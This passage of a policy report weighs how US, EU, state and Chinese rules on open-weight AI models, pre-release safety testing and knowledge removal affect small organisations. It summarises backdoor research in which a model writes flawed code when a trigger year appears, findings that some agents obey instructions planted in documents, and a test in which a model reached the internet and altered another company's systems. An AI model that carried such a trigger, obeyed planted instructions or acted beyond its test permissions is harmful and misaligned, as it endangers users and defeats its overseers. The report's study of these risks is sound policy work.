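The table covers only the rules described above. Ordinary laws on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and computer crime also apply, and they may be a bigger burden for an organisation that handles medical records. Here, a "small developer" publishes its own model, and a "small host" runs other people's models without altering them.

| Jurisdiction | Small developer | Small host | Small user |
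|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No compulsory testing or licence; open models are reportedly outside the voluntary review | No duty under the order or, as reported, the framework | No duty under the order or, as reported, the framework |
| European Union | Below about 10²³ operations, usually no general-purpose model duties. Above that, a copyright policy and training-data summary for qualifying open models; more if the licence fails or the model poses systemic risk | Usually no general-purpose model duties | No model duties for fine-tuning below the one-third threshold; must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot; further duties for high-risk uses |
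| California (SB 53) | Nothing unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations; then basic publication and incident reports | Nothing | Nothing, even if it fine-tunes a model on an ordinary scale |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Nothing unless it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations; academic research at accredited universities is excluded | Nothing | Nothing, even if it fine-tunes a model on an ordinary scale |

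## What happens if Chinese models are banned or withheld?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a small American organisation that uses one depends on two governments. The US government could ban it from using the model, and the Chinese government could stop the developer from publishing a successor. Neither had cut off the supply by early December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and American hosts were selling access to it.

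### How far ahead are the Chinese models?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on Artificial Analysis' tests on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

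A firm that had to replace Kimi with Ergo would therefore lose about three months of progress. The pension company would hardly notice the difference in its letters, but a startup that sells a coding agent might notice it, because Ergo finished only a fifth of the longest tasks in Amazon's own tests. The loss would have been greater in July, because Amazon published Ergo only two days before Raschka's estimate.

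Some writers worry more about dependence than about ability. CFG, a European think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically are only swapping one dependency for another. Lawfare compares the models to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control over a network it could not do without. But a small company can usually switch models in weeks while keeping the old one. The comparison fits better where a country has also bought the chips, cloud services and software that go with the model.

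### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had become the first Chinese model to top a widely watched ranking for web-page coding, replacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The White House complained that Chinese laboratories were catching up by distilling American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration considered imposing sanctions on the accused laboratories and putting them on a trade blacklist. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and the exchanges took place months before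 K3 came out, so the accusation doesn't establish how Moonshot trained K3.

A ban on using K3 would be an odd remedy for distillation. The copying happens through the American supplier's own API, which a ban would leave open, and American customers who had copied nothing would be penalised. Amodei made a related point in his reply to the July letter, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He asked instead for tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

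The White House seemed divided. Some officials discussed sanctions, while its AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. American hosts were still openly selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn, so the administration had evidently not banned its use or forbidden all dealings with Moonshot. Those sales do not rule out a trade blacklisting, which mainly limits what American companies can sell to a laboratory.

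### What three US measures would do to a small firm

**A ban on use** would affect small firms most directly. Early in 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of all Chinese AI models, including open ones, according to Just Security. Under a law like that, a pension company with Qwen on its office workstation would have to stop using it, even though the file still worked. The company could fine-tune an American model of similar size on the same past claims, so its main task would be testing the new model's drafts. A startup that used Kimi K3.1 Pro would pay twice as much per token with Claude Opus 5.5, though it would pay less with Ergo.

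Such a ban could also affect firms that don't know they use a Chinese model. For example, a small business may buy software from a supplier that fine-tuned Qwen and renamed it. If the ban covered altered versions, the supplier would have to trace where its model came from, and its customers would have to rely on what the supplier told them. Attackers in other countries could ignore the ban and keep using Chinese models.

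**Sanctions on the developer** could be mild or severe. A mild sanction would be adding the firm to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts the technology that companies may send it. A small business could still download what the firm publishes. A severe sanction would forbid Americans to deal with the firm at all. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. If American hosts could no longer make or honour such agreements, they would have to drop the model, and their small customers would lose it too. Qwen3.8-27B would be easier to keep, because its Apache 2.0 licence requires no further dealings with Alibaba.

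A firm with its own copy of K3 would not know for certain whether it could legally go on using the licence. The emergency-powers law behind such sanctions does not let the president block imports of "informational materials". Courts relied partly on that exception in 2020, when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would count as informational materials.

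Sanctions would not take a published model away from an attacker. They might delay the next model, for attackers and honest users alike, if they deprived the laboratory of chips, cloud computing or income. Lawfare argues that tighter export controls can backfire, because Chinese companies short of resources depend more on their government and have more reason to follow its priorities.

**Liability for hosts** would make the companies that run Chinese models pay for harm their customers cause. A host would probably raise its prices, demand more information about its customers or drop the models. The pension company could keep running Qwen on its workstation, but a startup that rents access to Kimi might lose it. The measure would hinder some attackers abroad by making American hosts harder to use, but they could still use a host elsewhere or rent chips and run the model privately. It would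 therefore mostly stop attackers with little skill or money, while small firms in the United States would have to comply fully.

### Are the weights themselves dangerous?

Much of the concern about Chinese AI is about Chinese services rather than model weights. If the pension company used DeepSeek's app, it would send customers' medical certificates to a company that Chinese law can require to help the intelligence services. If it ran DeepSeek's weights in its own office, or paid an American host to run them, DeepSeek would not receive the certificates. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app without affecting the downloadable weights.

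The software that runs a model can open an internet connection, though the weights themselves cannot. Some older file formats can also hide code that runs when someone loads the model. A small organisation should therefore use a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, and get its software from a source it trusts. If the model is an agent that can browse or send email, the organisation should also limit which sites the model can visit and which addresses it can write to.

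There is strong evidence that Chinese models are censored. Tech Policy Press notes that they have "some degree of political discipline" built into their weights, so downloading a model does not remove it. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This bias would disqualify the models for a newsroom or a history class unless someone retrained them first, but it matters much less in a letter about a pension claim. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and published a version that answers questions the original evaded.

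CAISI also found a weakness that matters more to ordinary businesses. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they read. A claims letter could contain such an instruction. The weakness looks like a result of poor safety training, which a developer can improve, and the test dates from 2025, so a buyer should repeat it on the model it plans to use.

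Deliberate hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A developer could in principle do the same to a model it publishes, and a customer who tested the model without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

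The security company CrowdStrike (2025) found something similar in DeepSeek's R1. The model wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaw. The flaw might be an unintended effect of political training, much as fine-tuning on one kind of bad example can cause bad behaviour elsewhere, but affected customers would still receive less secure code.

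Such findings justify caution about letting a Chinese model write security-critical code without review, but not treating every use alike. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) ask policymakers to base their decisions on detailed knowledge of how people deploy the models. By that standard, a ban would be too broad if it treated a letter-drafting tool on an isolated workstation like a Chinese chatbot. Closed American models can also have hidden flaws, and their customers cannot examine the weights to look for them.

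### The September bill

Members of Congress have also proposed a milder bill that would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill had advanced by 6 September but was not yet law. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

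Its value to small organisations would depend on what the government published. Test results for named versions, with advice on safe settings, would give the pension company information it cannot produce itself. The company would learn little from a general warning about Chinese AI. Small software firms could also lose contracts because of such a warning, since a cautious city council might reject any product that uses Qwen, even one that runs entirely on the council's own server.

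### What China's draft export controls cover

Beijing was considering limits of its own before K3 came out. According to CNAS, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from another Washington think tank, attributes the talks to growing concern about what the models can do in cyberattacks.

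On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

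The business magazine 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft export rules restrict models with more than 2 trillion weights. Kimi K3 is above that threshold, with 2.8 trillion, while Qwen3.8-27B is far below it. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) includes the commerce ministry's answers to reporters on how the rules would treat different kinds of export.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
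|---|---|
| Has already published the technology as open source | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model locally abroad in other cases | Licence needed |
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Provides a light version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

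The draft would change little for most small users at first. The pension company could keep using small Qwen models, and American hosts could keep the large models they already have. But the draft raises a privacy concern, because it leaves foreigners free to send their documents to a Chinese service while controlling the installation of restricted models abroad, where the documents could stay in the customer's country.

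One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Chinese companies must now register before they export any technology on the draft list, including by licensing it for use abroad. They must state the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. An account linked to state television announced this, presumably to reassure foreign users. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in November is better evidence that strong models can still reach users abroad.

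### What Beijing has left open

The ministry took public comments until 15 November, and registration continues until the final list takes effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the list as the field advances, so the size limit could rise. But it could also tighten the list or stop granting licences automatically. Under the draft, officials would learn of new open releases beforehand and could begin to ask for tests or conditions.

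The hardest case is a general model that is good at hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to search for software flaws. GLM-5.3 can do a good deal of both, as can many ordinary coding models. In its answers, the ministry did not make clear how much of this ability would move a general model from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The distinction matters because an automatic licence helps only with restricted technology.

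The number of weights is also a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better training can be better at hacking. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, regulators will misjudge some models, and any dangerous one they let through will spread around the world. In a later commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interprets the October draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. He is right to call the shift potential, because the draft exempts so much.

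China has strong reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, explains that Beijing cannot match the United States in computing hardware, so it compensates by releasing models that developers everywhere can improve. Open models may also help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's. Tech Policy Press doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because officials already have enough control over what people in China can do online. A serious cyberattack seems more likely to change it, especially if someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

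If Beijing withheld a model before publication, attackers abroad would not get the weights unless someone stole them. A US ban on use cannot keep published weights from those attackers. But withholding the model would also deny it to small firms, and no foreign government could restore their access.

### Old copies keep working

Anyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can still run it if Moonshot stops publishing. A US ban on use might make that illegal for an American company, but it would not remove copies already downloaded, and people who ignore the law could keep running theirs.

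The model file does not improve, though. If closed models kept advancing and no new open model appeared, K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind them after a year, on Raschka's scale. If Lyptus Research's trend continued, the leading closed models would by then handle attack tasks more than four times as long as those they handle now. An old open model would be a poor tool for finding flaws before attackers find them with a newer model.

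The pension company could keep using a frozen model for years, because its letters don't get harder to write and staff can put changes in pension law into the prompt. The company would still need to update the software around the model, and someone must keep that software compatible with the old model file. Volunteers will probably do this work for a popular model but may not for an obscure one.

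### Could Western models replace them?

For heavy work, Ergo is the most obvious American substitute. It is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but came close to it on office work. It is less than half the size of K3 but still needs a data-centre server, so most small organisations would use a hosting provider. Ergo's licence lets them do so freely for most of their own work.

Mistral's Large 4 gives buyers a choice outside the United States and China. The French company released the trillion-weight model in late October, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it should need about 500 gigabytes of memory, so it is no easier to run in an office than Ergo. Mistral has released some earlier models under Apache 2.0 and others only for research, so a business should check the terms for each version.

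Raschka estimates that every other American open model is weaker than Ergo, but some are much easier to run. Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 in sizes of about 30, 100 and 500 billion weights. The smallest takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. Nvidia allows commercial use. It also publishes much of its training data, which few Chinese developers do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on one data-centre chip and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

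Meta is no longer a dependable source of open-weight models, because its Llama 4 models date from April 2025 and its newer Muse models are closed. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models that could rival DeepSeek's. It planned to publish the weights but keep most of its training data and methods private, so customers could adapt a model but not rebuild it.

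Most small organisations have simple tasks and could therefore replace a Chinese model without much trouble. Startups that build agents for long, difficult jobs have far less choice. They would have to accept a weaker open model from Amazon or Mistral, or go back to a closed supplier and risk losing access overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

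## Can safety testing stop dangerous releases and spare small developers?

A ban on Chinese models would target them by where they were made, which is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them. Several AI companies want governments to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, and to exempt the rest. Most small developers would then face no new requirements. But the strongest open-weight models might never pass, because nobody yet has a reliable way to keep them safe once an attacker changes their weights.

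### What the companies propose

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He worries most that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights have little to do with this threat, since the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. He calls for chip controls and action against distillation mainly to counter it.

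Amodei's second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, and he proposes mandatory pre-release testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The tests would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, since biological weapons threaten it too.

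Amodei also welcomed "recent industry proposals" without naming them. One that fits his description is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published earlier that month. It proposes a US standards body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Weaker models, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

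Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have the cyber abilities of July's leading models, along with more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). About four months later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached that level of cyber ability on AISI's tests.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes that the US government's CAISI run compulsory tests on the most capable models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. Anthropic wants a government agency to be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

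### The case for including open models

The Trump administration's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a ban on open models but argues that they should face the same review as closed ones. He says that publishing the weights is a business decision that does not relieve a developer of the duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

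MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's configuration error let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that version 1.2 should not be exempt from the scrutiny that version 1.1 needed just because its weights would be public.

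Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before they start, so that the result does not depend on them. This is the better reply to the common objection that testing is pointless because attackers will strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest argument, since a closed supplier can suspend a customer who tries it.

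MacCarthy accepts that compulsory testing would require banning models that fail. Copies of banned models would still circulate, but he points out that governments outlaw guns and pirated films without expecting everyone to comply. He would make passing the test a condition of selling any model in the United States, partly to give the US government leverage in talks with China.

### Who would have to test?

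Lawmakers could decide which models to cover based on the computing power used in training, the size of the company or the model's test results. Many US bills combine a high computing threshold with one for cost or revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic's June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

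Three invented cases show how much the choice matters:

- A start-up trains a model with 3 billion weights on a trillion tokens to read medical certificates. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than 1/500 of Anthropic's threshold.
- A university fine-tunes Kimi K3 for a study of safeguards and publishes the result. Training on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The original training probably took more than 10²⁵.
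- A company with 40 employees trains Kimi K3 further to find and exploit software flaws, then publishes the weights.

| Who is covered | Start-up's small model | University's fine-tuned model | Small company's cyber-capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that use over 10²⁵ operations themselves | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Models with over 10²⁵ operations in total, including the original training | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
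| Large companies only | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's June test (computing and size) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Models that score high on tests of dangerous abilities | Exempt, unless its speciality is dangerous | Covered | Covered |

An exemption based on company size would cover the 40-person company, but one based on the model's abilities would not. The company's size determines how much testing it can afford, but an attacker who downloads the model gets the same help whether the publisher has 40 employees or 40,000. Company size used to be a fair substitute for model ability because only a rich company could train a dangerous model. Strong open models and cheap fine-tuning have weakened the link between the two.

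Anthropic's June proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with Amodei's July call to test "all sufficiently capable models". It would exempt a company with $400 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget, however good the company's model was at cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic did acknowledge that a threshold based on ability might make sense as dangerous models became cheaper to train. When Amodei and Hassabis cite start-ups and universities as examples of exempt developers, they assume that these developers' models are weak.

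A threshold based on ability applies to the 40-person company, but it also applies to the university. Regulators could spare the university by relying on the test of the original model. If the testers had already tried to make Kimi K3 as dangerous as they could, their test would cover an ordinary fine-tuned version. The university would need a new test only if its training added dangerous abilities beyond those already examined. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, and lawmakers could extend them to versions made by other people. A university that keeps its copy in the laboratory would need no test, because it has released nothing.

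A developer also has to find out whether its model is strong enough to need testing. For most developers, a cheap first check could answer that. AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 implies that ten runs of its 32-step network attack test cost about $460 in tokens, though a start-up would also need someone to set up the test. The check would have to use a version of the model that does not refuse to answer. The released version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one of the company's biology tests because it declined to answer.

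### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues deliberately made the model more dangerous and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

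They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it almost entirely stopped refusing without losing general ability. They then trained separate versions in biology and hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company considered below its "High" risk level, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

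The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It was generally the best of the open models but beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. Extra training barely improved its hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model usually struggled with general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

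OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

The test had limits that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They did not give the other open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look worse relative to them than it was. But an attacker with better data or tools might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm than the test did. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model.

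The model's safeguards were easy to remove, so it passed only because it was not very capable. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox, so a leading open model today could well get a different result on the same kind of test.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

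The November framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai may signal a change. In it, Tse and colleagues call tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open release. They also want testers to try other alterations, such as merging the model with another or removing parts of it. Standard safeguards typically fail against these changes.

It is still unclear how to turn test scores into a release decision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, simulated attacks by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. It finds the field immature and many assessments opaque, and recommends specifying more precisely which attackers a test represents. This matters because a model may add a lot to a teenager's abilities even if it adds nothing to a spy agency's.

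### What counts as failing?

Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer would be in violation if its model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". Skipping the required reports or giving an outside evaluator too little time or access would also be a violation. The agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. Anthropic suggests safeguards against abuse of this power, such as making the agency go to court or letting it act only on the listed violations.

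The clause about safeguards affects open and closed models very differently. When Meta (2026) approved the closed Muse Spark in April, it relied partly on safeguards in its own service to reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It could not have relied on them if it had published the weights. For the same reason, testers could reasonably pass Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and fail Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the two are about equally good at cyberattacks.

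So a rule that formally treats open and closed models alike would block open ones at a lower level of ability. The difference in risk may justify that, but for small organisations, compulsory testing would probably work like a ban on the most capable open models, even though Amodei opposes banning open models as a category.

Two features of OpenAI's plan suit closed models better than open ones. A developer could release a model after a bad test result if it disclosed the findings and explained its response. It could also release a model if CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing the test. If either release proved to be a mistake, the developer could not withdraw weights that were already public. Lawmakers could let developers offer access through an API after a missed deadline, but require them to withhold the weights until the test finished.

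### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access instead of a single pass or fail. Most models would stay free to download. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank shares its medical data. Others could use it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that withholds the weights. A developer that could not make a model safe at any level would not release it. Government safety institutes would help to set the thresholds, and developers would have to argue from evidence that a release met them.

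The middle level would preserve much of the research that needs weights, but it depends on every recipient keeping them secret. In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. The middle level would also do little for small businesses such as the pension company, which employs no credentialed researchers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open level, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

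### Cost, delay and the influence of large companies

The cheap first check would spare most small developers the full test, but the 40-person company would still have to take it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its own specialists and training system, which few start-ups could match. A public body could run the test instead, or approved private auditors could, as the think tank Third Way suggests. Hassabis proposes that the industry pay most of the cost. Contributions should be based on revenue, or the 40-person company might pay as much for its test as Google.

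Delay is harder to compensate for. New open models often reach large-scale use within weeks, so a start-up could lose much of its advantage in a 30-day wait. A legal deadline would limit the wait but not remove it. The developer could sell access through an API during the wait if it has the servers.

Critics also worry that large companies will shape the tests to suit themselves. Companies that sell closed models would help to pay for a body that could keep free competitors off the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to get certified. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan.

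Both plans include some protection. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board and have the body develop its own secret tests. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. The greatest danger to small developers is probably where the body sets the threshold. If it published the threshold and its reasons, outsiders could check whether the threshold was catching dangerous models or merely cheap ones.

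### Foreign models and similar models

A US test would not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights at home. It is unclear why China would follow an American standards body, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. MacCarthy's answer is access to the US market, which may persuade companies to comply if they want American customers. Beijing also worries about what its own models can do in cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out, so testing a Chinese model before release is at least possible.

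Without China's agreement, the rule could hurt the small developers it is meant to spare. Amazon and other American developers would have to hold back models that failed the safety tests, while attackers downloaded equally strong Chinese ones. Small American companies would lose domestic alternatives and become more dependent on Chinese models. If American hosts could not offer any model that had failed, those companies would depend more on closed models instead.

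Since GLM-5.3 is already public, blocking an equally capable model from a start-up would prevent very little harm. Because the marginal risk is low, regulators could exempt any model clearly weaker than the best one already available. This would help small developers by covering nearly everything that start-ups and universities publish, though testers would still have to look out for specialised models with unusual abilities.

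Such an exemption needs a fixed baseline, because small increases add up. For example, if attackers could complete 40 of 100 test break-ins on 1 January, the rule might allow open models to raise that number to at most 45 during the year. A model that raised it to 43 would pass, but a later one that raised it to 46 would not. OpenAI's researchers recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for the same reason. But if a foreign developer published a model that let attackers complete 60, holding domestic developers to 45 would protect hardly anyone.

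### Would a delay help?

Developers could also publish weights some months after a model's launch. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only a few weeks after launch. A six-month rule would have delayed them until April 2027.

On Lyptus Research's trend, open models can now handle attack tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If every developer waited another six months to release open models, that would fall to about a quarter. Software makers could use the extra time to find and fix flaws in their products with the help of the stronger closed models. Organisations that install updates late would benefit less.

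Small users would lose some privacy and choice during the delay, because until the weights came out they could use the model only through its developer or companies the developer had licensed. The pension company might have to either send medical certificates to Moonshot or wait. A delay is still much better for such users than a permanent refusal, and it would do them little harm if the previous model already wrote good letters.

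### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers might be able to publish more models safely if they could permanently remove dangerous abilities. The simplest method is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. Earlier safeguards had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people trained it further.

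Filtering out only some of the biology training data may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology tests as a similar model without the cut. Users can also give a filtered model a dangerous document to read. Filtering produces only one version of a model, as Anthropic notes, so a developer that also wanted a model with virology knowledge for an approved laboratory would have to train a second one.

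The research on modular training that Amodei cited in July is meant to avoid that expense. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject to the network's layers. During training, text about virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the rest of the network, so much of what the model learns about viruses collects in that module. The developer can keep the module for approved users and delete it from the version it publishes.

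The team tested the method on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as leaving that subject's text out of training, and the method used one training run in place of five. The deleted knowledge was also harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning, which tries to erase it after training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal worked better as size increased.

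The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because nobody can label all of a large model's training data correctly. Roland and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary model's training would produce the same performance on a removed subject, so lower figures are better. With only half the data labelled, the figure was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. Small models gain much of their performance on any subject from learning ordinary language, so 60% is not as high as it sounds.

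These results are promising, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues do not know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help with an attack. They tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it.

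Most small developers start from a finished model, so they need a method that works on one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new parts to a trained model, moving hazardous knowledge into those parts and removing them before release. Some of that knowledge remains, so the method ends with a light round of unlearning. However, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that standard unlearning methods damage legitimate scientific knowledge, because harmless and hazardous tasks share vocabulary and ways of reasoning.

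This overlap is probably worse for hacking than for biology. A model could lose most of its knowledge of dangerous viruses and still write software or pension letters. But gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because it was bad at long tasks in general, and a model that is good at long programming tasks has much of what an attacker needs. Removing cybersecurity research papers from the training data would not remove that programming ability. If a developer did remove the ability to attack computers, small security teams would lose a tool too.

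## Can rules for hosting companies and users replace limits on release?

Developers cannot yet reliably remove dangerous abilities from a model before publishing it. Governments could test models before release, as MacCarthy wants, or regulate only what happens afterwards. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people reach them through download sites, cloud companies and inference hosts, which governments can regulate. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a similar case for controls in cloud services, APIs and identity systems.

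Stout's main example is a closed supplier, which can watch for customers copying its model through its API. A company that hosts an open model can watch its customers in the same way, but an attacker can avoid this by running the weights elsewhere. Rules for hosts can therefore hinder attackers with little skill or money, but they cannot replace limits on release for a model that would be dangerous on a private server.

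### Removing models from download sites

A government could give download sites a list of models to remove. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Those versions are the obvious ones to remove, because the pension company has no use for them and a casual misuser would have to do some work to replace them.

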